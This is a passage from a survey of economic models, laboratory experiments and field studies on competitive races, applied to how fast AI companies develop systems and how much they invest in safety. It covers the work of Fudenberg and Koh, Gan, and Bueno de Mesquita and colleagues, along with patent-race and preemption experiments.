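The companies in the last section had finished systems and chose when to release them. Competition can also affect the earlier choice of how fast to make the next system more capable. A company that slows down to work on safety may fall behind its competitors, but an accident at any company could hurt them all.

### Cutting corners to win

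*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

In one case, two teams think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and *μ* is 2, so skill can matter twice as much as cutting corners. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, because a weak team takes risks to make up for its weakness. If each knows both, the chance is 42 per cent, because a team that finds a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With five teams, the chance is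 at least 60 per cent whatever they know.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about rivals is often dangerous, using a model in which the higher score always wins, so even a tiny lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. In its worked example, openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy only if small leads usually decide the race. The threshold is about where a side has a 65 per cent chance of winning with a lead equal to a tenth of what it could gain by abandoning safety altogether. If luck matters more than that, openness makes the race safer, because sides that are far apart compete less hard and sides that are level gain little by reducing safety.

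Secrecy can also make a side rush to catch up with a rival that is actually behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once, so it can't respond by slowing down if its rival slows down, or by speeding up if its rival cheats.

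### Keeping pace with safety

Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1985 model of preemption, and Andrew Koh allow such reactions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed, and sets a threshold of capability below which there is no danger. While the more capable firm is above that threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could happen at any moment.

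Suppose a firm at full speed raises its own profit by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent a year. The threshold advances at half of full speed, and the discount rate is 15 per cent. The hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold, though the paper also covers hazards that rise with the distance. Each firm's profit grows by 10 per cent a year if both race, and by 5 per cent a year with no danger if both keep pace with the threshold.

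A hazard of losing all future profits reduces their value just as a higher discount rate would. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, they give up 5 per cent a year in growth, so they are better off racing together only if the hazard rate is below 5 per cent a year. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 per cent a year, because the rival's progress still reduces its profit. It would therefore slow alone only to avoid a hazard rate above 10 per cent.

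| Hazard rate above the threshold | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Race, but not keep pace with safety for ever |
| 5% to 10% a year | Either |
| Above 10% a year | Keep pace with safety, but not race whatever happens |

In general, if the threshold advances at a fraction *g* of full speed, and full speed raises a firm's own profit at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If the threshold advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the cutoffs would be 2 and 4 per cent.

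A hazard rate low enough for the firms to race may still be very bad for everyone else. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 26 per cent. The firms in the model accept this risk because they would lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they cared about any other losses.

### Letting the rival catch up

This model is unusual in that a leader may choose to give up its lead. Only the more capable firm's position affects the danger, so the firm behind can race without adding to it. The leader stops at the threshold or some distance above it, and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, they advance together.

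To see whether this is worthwhile, suppose the leader in the example is at the threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival, and earns 10 a year. If it slows to the pace of safety, the rival catches up in two years. The leader's profit stays at 10 during that time, because its own progress and its rival's cancel out. The table gives the present value of its future profits.

| Hazard rate | Race from the start | Let the rival catch up, then both race | Let the rival catch up, then both keep pace with safety |
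|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 125.0 | 109.9 | 91.4 |
| 8% | 76.9 | 74.3 | 91.4 |
| 12% | 58.8 | 60.9 | 91.4 |

At a hazard rate of 3 per cent, the leader races whatever it expects its rival to do. At 12 per cent, it slows down even if it expects a race later, because two years without danger are worth more than the lead. At 8 per cent, it keeps racing unless it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up, in which case it gives up the lead. Similarly, the leader in the second example of the 1985 model could accept losing its lead only if it trusted its rival not to start a race afterwards.

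A pause can also come too late to be worthwhile, because systems already above the threshold remain dangerous while the firms wait for safety to catch up. If the firms are level and the hazard rate is 8 per cent, pausing is better for them only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they race for ever, since most of the benefit of stopping is too far away. At a hazard rate of 12 per cent, the limit rises to 3.9 years.

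### Progress out of sight

In the model so far, each firm can see how capable the other is. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before new capabilities become visible, a firm can race secretly and build a lead that its rival can't close.

How much the delay matters depends on the hazard rate. In the example, the firms can keep pace with safety at a hazard rate of 8 per cent if the delay is less than about eight years. At 6 per cent the limit is about two years, and at 5.5 per cent about one. Below 5 per cent the firms race even with no delay, and above 10 per cent they can keep pace with safety whatever the delay. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer restraint. These limits would be much shorter in a faster industry. If profits, safety and danger all moved ten times as fast, the two-year limit would fall to about eleven weeks.

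Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could reveal a company's progress before it releases anything. Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest keeping progress private, because its teams cut corners when they discover that the race is close. The recommendations differ because the rivals can use the information in different ways. If they choose only once, they can only adjust their risks to the strength of the competition. If they can respond to each other, they can also use the information to punish a rival that breaks an agreement.

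### Why danger deters in one model and not in another

Competitors in Tan's model ignore the size of a shared catastrophe because holding back doesn't make it less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back does make catastrophe less likely, because if the leader pauses, safety can catch up and eliminate the hazard.

A firm that is level with its rival is closer to the position Tan describes. If it pauses and the rival races on, the danger is as high as before. But the rival is now the leader, and if the hazard rate is above 10 per cent, it would itself do better to slow down. So the first firm can pause and rely on its rival's self-interest. By applying this argument repeatedly, Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date, even when firms can base their decisions on everything that has happened so far. (This result requires that safety advances at more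 than half of full speed and that the firms discount the future heavily enough.)

Tan doesn't allow for such a response, because the first deployment ends the game and nobody can slow down later.

Greater danger also means different things in the two papers. Tan increases the damage a catastrophe would do, while Fudenberg and Koh increase its likelihood and keep the damage fixed at the loss of all future profits. A higher likelihood discourages racing in Tan's model too, because an unsafe system wins no prize, but the effect is weak. In the last section's example, where winning was worth 100 and deploying cost 10, deploying first is still better than coming second unless the system's chance of being safe is below 10 per cent.

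Tan contrasts AI with a nuclear standoff. If a country can avoid a war by holding its fire, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model is in a similar position, since it can avoid the disaster by holding back. An AI company would be in that position if delay let safety research catch up and if the company were so far ahead that its pause alone would delay the most advanced systems. When several companies are almost level, a pause helps only if the others respond to it.

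### The prize and the uncounted danger

Even companies that would all prefer to go slower may race, for two separate reasons. Each wants to win customers from the others, and each ignores the harm its haste might do to the others. Gan (2026) tries to measure both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan's model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its AI more capable and 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower company has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer with dangerous systems. A catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of all three. If no catastrophe happens, they compete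 for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning it.

In the main example, the racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule gave them all the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

If one of the three companies delays by a month, it loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff through discounting and another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the prize. The delay makes all three companies safer, but the company counts only its own third of the benefit. It therefore delays only if that third is worth at least 2.75 per cent of its payoff, which requires a total benefit of at least 8.25 per cent. Under a common rule, the benefit to all three companies counts, but the 2.5 per cent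 loss does not, because the other companies gain what one loses in the contest. A month's delay is then worthwhile if its total benefit exceeds 0.25 per cent of one company's payoff.

Gan also removes each of the two causes separately.

| Reasons to hurry, besides discounting | Benefit needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power used to raise capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
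|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and the uncounted danger | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The uncounted danger only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize while the companies still ignore the danger to each other lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement under a common rule. If they already count that danger, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33 to 6 per cent, or 39 per cent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other. Ignoring two-thirds of the benefit of delay triples the effect of the prize, so either cause alone produces a much slower race than the two together. We therefore can't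 attribute 91 per cent of the danger to the contest.

### How much rests on assumptions

Gan took the 18-month race and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing companies would use half of their computing power to raise capability, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. So the contest accounts for whatever part of the assumed speed the other causes can't explain. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be if the scenario were right, but it isn't evidence that real companies are racing for a prize.

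In the fitted contest, a head start gives a company a moderate advantage. With a one-year lead over two equal rivals, it would win the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three were level.

The split changes a lot if the danger is smaller. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe in the race, the contest explains 69 per cent of the gap if removed first and 20 per cent if removed second, or 44 per cent on average. Below about 12 per cent, the contest explains none of the gap, because discounting and the uncounted danger would already make the companies go faster than Gan assumed. In surveys, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 to 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe, but they were not asked about a takeoff at full speed, for which Gan reasonably expects a higher figure.

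The model also can't reproduce the assumed race if a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months. This is a serious limitation, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. In a short takeoff, the danger is concentrated in a few months, so hurrying through them avoids more of it. If the contest is as strong as in the main example, companies facing a takeoff of a year or less use as much computing power as they can for capability.

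Delay is valuable only because safety research progresses in the meantime. Without that progress, a slower company would just spend longer with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise depends on a safety threshold that keeps moving while the firms wait.

The 69-month figure also depends on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. By the end of the slow takeoff, each company has almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, so it can finish while using only 0.06 per cent of its computing power to raise capability. If investors paid for the computers because they expected a race, an agreement to go slowly would presumably slow this growth too. A more modest common rule, which could delay the takeoff by no more than a year, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per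 cent.

### One company slowing down alone

Suppose only one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule. The other two respond by cutting the share of their computing power that goes to raising capability, from 50 to 35 per cent, and still finish the takeoff in about 20 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that would occur if all three slowed down. Most of the fall comes from the careful company's own systems becoming safer. The chance would have fallen to 61 per cent even if its rivals had not responded.

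When one company slows down slightly, its rivals may even speed up. They slow down in response only if the prize is large enough compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each company keeps, and with four, more than eight times.

More safety work doesn't solve the problem either. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the racing companies would use all the rest to raise capability. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, or to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to have little effect on speed.

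In Gan's model, each company chooses one pace for the whole takeoff, so none can offer to slow down for as long as the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can make that offer, and the threat to resume racing can sustain an agreement. Gan's results therefore apply to unconditional restraint, and less to a company that slows down only as long as its rivals do.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all voluntarily choose the pace of the common rule. This resembles an earlier result about a leader whose purchase reveals its secret, because in both cases there is no reason to hurry for a lead that would disappear immediately. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign competitors would also benefit from the published discoveries.

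### How many companies?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Investing in safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe but delays its arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

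The paper identifies a critical number of firms above which a firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose rather than gain, but races anyway. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it safely, and that every firm would lose 300 in a catastrophe. If there are two firms and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the winner can expect 80 − 60, a gain of 20. If there are five firms and they cut enough corners to raise the chance to 30 per cent, the winner can expect 70 − 90, a loss of 20. Each firm still has reason to race, because it can expect to lose 90 if it lets a rival win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that the firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

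This is the same trap as Tan's "suicide region", but it has a different cause. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe is enough to make the race a losing one. Here, more competitors can be enough, because each additional firm makes the others spend less on safety. A merger might therefore get the firms out of the trap even if the technology became no safer.

The critical number of firms also determines whether restricting resources such as computing power helps. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical number, the extra resources also make AGI safer, because firms have more to lose from a catastrophe and spend some of the extra on safety. Above that number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with two or three companies and improve it in one with ten, though the critical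 number depends on the technology and the size of the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a single firm's restraint. If a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A careful government project could have a similar effect. Such a commitment is hard to make credible, because once its rivals slow down, the firm could break it to get ahead of them.

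In earlier models of technology adoption, extra competitors often delayed the first purchase because they shortened the leader's advantage. With AI, they usually make matters worse, because being first matters more and each company bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. In Gan's main example, two companies would use 11 per cent of their computing power to raise capability, three would use 50 per cent, and four would use all of it. That calculation assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, more competition can slow individual companies, but the total danger still rises with each company added, from one up to five.

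## Laboratory experiments with people

The firms in these models calculate exactly when it is best to adopt and expect their rivals to do the same. Real people may rush without a threat from a rival, or wait despite one. In a laboratory, experimenters set the value of waiting and pay people according to their choices, so they can measure how early people move relative to the best date. This is much harder with real companies, because nobody knows their best dates.

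### Investing alone

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, studied when people invest if they have no rivals. Each person watched a project's value on a screen, where it moved randomly but tended to rise, and chose when to invest. Investing cost a fixed amount, and the opportunity could vanish at any moment. As in real-option theory, the best policy is to invest once the value has risen far enough above the cost.

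In the working-paper version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, 69 people played 80 rounds each. On average, they came close to the best policy when it required only a short wait. They invested too early when it required more patience, but had nearly reached the best policy by the last 20 rounds. They learned reliably from the profit they lost by investing too soon. Early investment is therefore not in itself evidence that people fear a rival, because beginners also invest early when they have no rival.

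### Three investors and one prize

The same economists then added competition in *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010). Three people watched the same project. The first to invest received its value minus their own cost, and the other two got nothing. The 72 participants formed new groups of three each round, 600 groups in total. The project's value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 per cent five times a second. The computer drew each person's cost at random between 50 and 80 and showed it only to that person. Nobody found out whether a rival had invested until the round was over.

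Half of the participants had a short-lived project, which lasted 29 seconds on average, and half had a long-lived one, which lasted 67 seconds. A lone investor should wait until a short-lived project is worth 1.5 times its cost and a long-lived one 1.8 times. At a cost of 60, these thresholds are 90 and 108. With two rivals, theory predicts that an investor with that cost will invest when either type of project is worth slightly less than 67. Waiting for more profit increases the risk that a rival with a lower cost will invest first, and this risk matters far more than how long the project lasts.

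Each participant played ten rounds alone, then 25 in groups, then ten more alone. Anderson and colleagues' 2008 working paper gives the median values at which people invested in the first ten solo rounds and in the group rounds. The table compares these medians with the theoretical thresholds for a cost of 65, the middle of the cost range.

| Project | Theory, alone | Observed, alone | Theory, with two rivals | Observed, with two rivals |
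|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 97.5 | About 80 | Just under 70 | 66 or 67 |
| Long-lived | 117 | About 87 | Just under 70 | 66 or 67 |

Competition clearly made people invest earlier, but they already invested too early when alone. By this rough comparison, their early investing when alone accounts for more than half of the gap between the best threshold for a lone investor and what people did in groups. With more practice alone, they would probably have waited longer, and the effect of competition would have looked larger.

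When the project lasted longer, investors without rivals waited for a higher value before investing, but there was no detectable effect on investors with rivals. The theory had predicted both results. If AI companies behaved similarly, better testing methods would delay a release by a company with a secure lead but would do little to slow companies competing for a prize that goes entirely to the first to release.

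The person with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time, and the person with the highest cost won less than 5 per cent of the time. When the person with the middle cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs typically differed by only 2.5 points. So the project usually went to the person who could carry it out most cheaply, but that person invested early.

### Learning to hurry

The theory was less accurate about how much profit people would hold out for. It predicted that they would accept about one point less profit for every three points of extra cost, but most wanted roughly the same profit whatever their cost. In simulations against rivals who followed the theory, a person who used the best fixed profit target came within a cent a round of what the best strategy earned. People with high costs also had little reason to calculate carefully, because they rarely won. When Anderson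 and colleagues gave more weight to the choices with more money at stake, the predicted pattern partly reappeared.

The participants also became more hurried with experience. They began by holding out for a profit of 7 or 8 points, close to 7.5, the most profitable fixed target against the rivals they faced. The profit they held out for then fell by about 0.1 points a round with the short-lived project and 0.2 with the long-lived one, or by roughly 3 and 5 points over the 25 rounds. They therefore ended up hurrying more than was most profitable, but this lowered their earnings only a little, and their average earnings stayed close to the theoretical prediction.

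The reason seems to be that people reacted more strongly to being beaten than to winning too cheaply. For every point of profit that somebody lost to a faster rival, they lowered their target in the next round by about 0.4 points. Winners who discovered that they could have waited longer barely changed theirs. People investing alone had learned patience from their mistakes, while people with rivals learned haste. (These reactions explain only about 5 per cent of the variation in how people changed their targets.)

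Some of the haste persisted after the competition ended. People investing alone in the long-lived project did so at a mean value of 96 before the group rounds and 79 after them. With the short-lived project, the mean stayed at about 80. Anderson and colleagues attribute the drop to the experience of competing, since people who only ever invested alone became more patient over time.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that a threat of preemption makes people move early, because the same people faced the same kind of project with and without rivals. But it tests a harsher race than the 1985 model, since coming second paid nothing. Participants also had no way to agree to wait, because they couldn't see each other's moves, and the groups changed every round, so they couldn't build trust. Anderson and colleagues suggested that people might try to collude in groups of two. Nobody began with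 a lead, so the experiment cannot show how a leader reacts when a rival is catching up.

### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let players' leads grow and shrink. They recruited people online and paired them as two companies racing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player forward one and a half.

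Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

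The winner of a race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent chance of a setback. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

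The table shows the average payoffs if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One always Unsafe: its payoff, and the other's | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 and 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 and 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 and 5.4 | 6.8 |

At the two higher risks, both players would do much better if they agreed to be safe, but a single Unsafe choice is tempting at any of these risks. In a nine-round race against a player who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice wins the prize by half a step and carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. That choice is worth about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 if it is 90 per cent, compared with 59 for a tie.

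This may be why the experiment's main prediction failed. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. People chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. The researchers had also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but this choice did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

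The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the other groups, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference is significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis of the later rounds that controls for participants' characteristics and earlier choices. The groups also differed considerably in composition, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the low-risk group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group.

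### How the players reacted to each other

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The strongest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Suppose a player has a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both players chose Safe. By their estimates, the chance rises to about 65 per cent if the player chose Safe but the rival chose Unsafe. In a model that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect is less than half as large and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

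The effect of being ahead depended on what had just happened. The next table shows how being one step further ahead would change a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, according to the same estimates.

| Choices in the previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe with one more step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 43% |
| The player chose Safe, the rival Unsafe | 48% |
| The player chose Unsafe, the rival Safe | 54% |
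| Both chose Unsafe | 55% |

Being ahead made people more careful only if they had already been careful, and the effect was clearest if their rival had been careful too. Even this result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. Averaged over all four situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, though this could be due to chance. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development.

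The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe that had nothing to do with fear. Unsafe always earned more points in the current round, and only players who won or tied risked a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe at no risk. By contrast, an AI company that releases a dangerous system can cause an accident whether or not it is in the lead.

These estimates weakly support the stopping rule for a leader who fears that a rival will catch up. If both players have been choosing Safe, losing a one-step lead raises the leader's chance of choosing Unsafe from 43 to 50 per cent. The rival's choices seem to matter more than how close it is. When the rival chooses Unsafe, the lead shrinks by half a step, which by itself would raise the leader's chance of choosing Unsafe by about 4 percentage points. The leader's reaction to the choice itself raises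 it by 15 points. A leader might therefore stay careful while a careful rival catches up, but hurry when a rival starts to take risks.

Together, these variables explain little of what people did. The model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit from 0 to 1, is 0.04, though it tends to be low for individual yes-or-no choices and 0.2 would already be good. The lead also resulted from the players' own earlier choices, so people who are cautious for other reasons could produce some of the same patterns. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

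An Unsafe choice in this game is also very different from releasing an AI system, because it adds only a little to the player's risk and the player can go back to Safe in the next round. This makes it closer to the choice of speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model than to the single, irreversible purchase in the 1985 model. A setback also hurts only the player who took the risks, so the experiment does not test whether people would hold back from a disaster that harmed both sides, which is the point on which the models of AI companies differ most.

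### Leaders and followers in patent races

Experiments on patent races test more directly how hard a leader works as a rival gets closer. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) bases its experiment on the 1983 model in which a head start can make a rival give up. The first of two players to reach a set level of knowledge wins a prize. In each round, they choose no effort, low effort or high effort, and high effort costs more than three times as much as low effort. If both make an effort, each gains an extra point of knowledge by learning from the other. As in the 1983 model, a leader should hurry only when its lead is small, and tied players should both make a high effort.

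Kassab and Xie ran eight sessions of ten races each, starting some pairs level and giving one player a head start in others. As predicted, people made the most effort when they were level, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. There was also more waste in races that started level. But there was some waste in races with a head start, where the theory predicted none, so some players must have spent more than they should have. People also made more effort after a round in which they had learned from each other. Since this learning happened only when both had invested, the extra effort may partly be another case of people responding to what their rival had just done.

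An earlier experiment gave the theory less support. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a patent race with several stages, in which luck affected progress. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and people mostly did not respond to the size of the gap as predicted. Players who were level invested more near the end of the race, but people generally invested more as they advanced, so the closeness of the contest may not have been the reason.

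Followers made the least effort in Kassab and Xie's races, but Fernández Domingos and Han describe followers as the most inclined to take risks. This may be because a follower in a patent race must spend money that it will probably lose, while a follower in the AI game earned more money immediately by moving faster and risked a setback only if it caught up. An AI company that is behind may face either situation, depending on whether it can catch up by cutting tests or only by buying more computers.

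In patent races, haste wastes money but doesn't make the invention worse, so these experiments are evidence about the pace of development, not about releasing a product before it is ready. They also offer some evidence on whether rivals can agree to slow down. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

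## Field data: adoption dates in industry and hurried work in science

Outside the laboratory, economists see only when each firm moved, and they have to infer what it would have done without a rival.

### Why preemption is hard to see

Adoption dates alone don't reveal whether a firm bought early because it feared a rival. In the first example of the 1985 model, one firm buys a machine in year 2.2 and another in year 16.1. The first firm could earn 10 a year as the only owner, and it hurries because its rival might otherwise buy first. But a firm that could earn 16 a year would also buy in year 2.2, even without a rival threatening to buy first. The dates in an industry's records would be the same in both cases, and outsiders rarely know whether the machine earned 10 or 16.

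Adoption at about the same time is also hard to interpret, because firms may be racing or may all be responding to the same fall in price. Comparing markets with many competitors to markets with few doesn't isolate the effect of racing, because a market that attracts many firms usually has many customers, which is itself a reason to adopt early. The threat of preemption also leaves no record, since a rival that was a week from buying and gave up when another firm bought first looks the same as one that never considered buying.

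Economists can try to estimate what the machine was worth to each firm, then calculate when the firms would have bought it without the threat of preemption. Or they can look for a pattern that preemption would produce but falling prices would not.

### Hospitals and scanners

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, modeled American hospitals' purchases of magnetic resonance scanners as a timing game. His data followed hospitals over time, and they differed in when they adopted, how much competition they faced and how much demand there was. He estimated the profits and costs that would explain the dates they chose, then used those estimates to calculate how they would have behaved if competition had affected them differently.

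Competition can lower the hospitals' combined profit in two ways. A hospital that buys a scanner takes patients from its neighbours, which economists call business stealing. It may also buy too soon in order to be first. The first example of the 1985 model separates these effects. A single owner of both firms would buy one machine, in year 6.9, and gain 25. Two firms that commit to their dates gain only 17 between them, because the second buys a machine largely to take business from the first. If they can preempt each other, they gain 8 between them. Competition therefore costs them 17, of which 8 comes from business stealing and 9 from preemption.

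Preemption mattered much less among the hospitals. Schmidt-Dengler found that competition substantially changed adoption dates and combined payoffs, but mostly through business stealing. Preemption accounted for a significant but small share of the effect, so removing that motive alone would have changed purchase dates far less than removing competition altogether.

One possible reason is that neighbouring hospitals are often unequal. In the first example, a firm could ignore a rival that had to pay 41 per cent more for the machine, and a large hospital may likewise be able to ignore a small one. The estimate also depends on the model, since nobody observed the same hospitals without the motive to preempt. If Schmidt-Dengler's model was wrong about how much a hospital gained by being the only one with a scanner, its estimate of the preemption effect would be wrong too.

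### Drive-in cinemas

In *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern of preemption in the spread of drive-in cinemas in the United States between 1945 and 1957. They reasoned that opening early to keep a rival out makes sense only in medium-sized markets, because a second cinema is unlikely to open in a small market anyway, and others will open in a large market whatever the first owner does.

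Suppose a cinema costs 100 to build. A newcomer competing with another new cinema could expect to earn 60 in a small town, 105 in a medium-sized one and 200 in a city. If the first cinema were already well established, the newcomer could expect 10 less in each place. That would change the newcomer's decision only in the medium-sized town, where expected income would fall to 95, below the building cost, so the first owner has this reason to hurry only there.

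Gil and colleagues found that the pattern of early cinema openings fitted preemption in mid-sized markets. If cinemas had simply become cheaper or more popular everywhere, early openings should have become steadily more common as markets got larger, but they didn't. This is more convincing than a comparison of adoption dates alone, because another explanation would have to apply to mid-sized markets but not to larger ones. The test would miss some races. If two people both wanted to build in a town that could support only one cinema, they would be in the same position as Haddock's farmers, and might hurry even though the town was small.

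The economists then estimated a model of the industry to measure the effect. According to the published version of the study, preemption increased early entry by cinemas by up to 40 per cent. The 2021 draft put the maximum at 50 per cent, in mid-sized markets, and found no effect on the long-run number of cinemas. It also estimated that preemption raised the cost of entry by 5 per cent on average and lowered firms' expected value by 1 per cent.

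Preemption can change many opening dates without costing the firms much. In the first example it cost the leader more than two-thirds of its profit, but the cinema owners lost very little on average. Some presumably lost more, since the average includes markets where nobody had reason to hurry.

### Firms that are already established

The owner of an existing business is closer to the position of an AI developer with a lead. Cookson, in *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence*, studied American casinos that faced plans for a new casino nearby. Such plans let researchers see the threat of entry, which most industries' records do not show. Existing casinos expanded in response only if it was uncertain whether the new casino would open.

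That difference helps rule out growing local demand as the reason casinos expanded, since growing demand would encourage expansion in either case. The average expansion, 2,300 square feet, was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the rival's plan would fail. Cookson concluded that expansion deters entry, but some of the association could run the other way if casinos were more likely to expand when they expected a weak plan to fail.

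Cookson measured casino size, not adoption dates, and keeping a rival out is a different aim from getting ahead of it. An AI leader that is sure a rival will catch up cannot prevent this by releasing early, but it may still want to release early to win customers first.

Established makers of hard disk drives had strong reasons to preempt newcomers and a substantial cost advantage over them, yet they were slower to innovate because new drives would take sales from their old ones. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the industry from 1981 to 1998 and estimated that this concern about lost sales explained at least 51 per cent of the gap in timing between established firms and newcomers.

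An AI company with a popular product has a similar reason to wait, unless its customers would otherwise leave for a rival's better system.

### Measuring hurried work

These studies examine when firms invest, but not whether haste makes the product worse. A scanner bought too soon costs too much, but it still works. The best field evidence on quality comes from science, where researchers compete to publish first.

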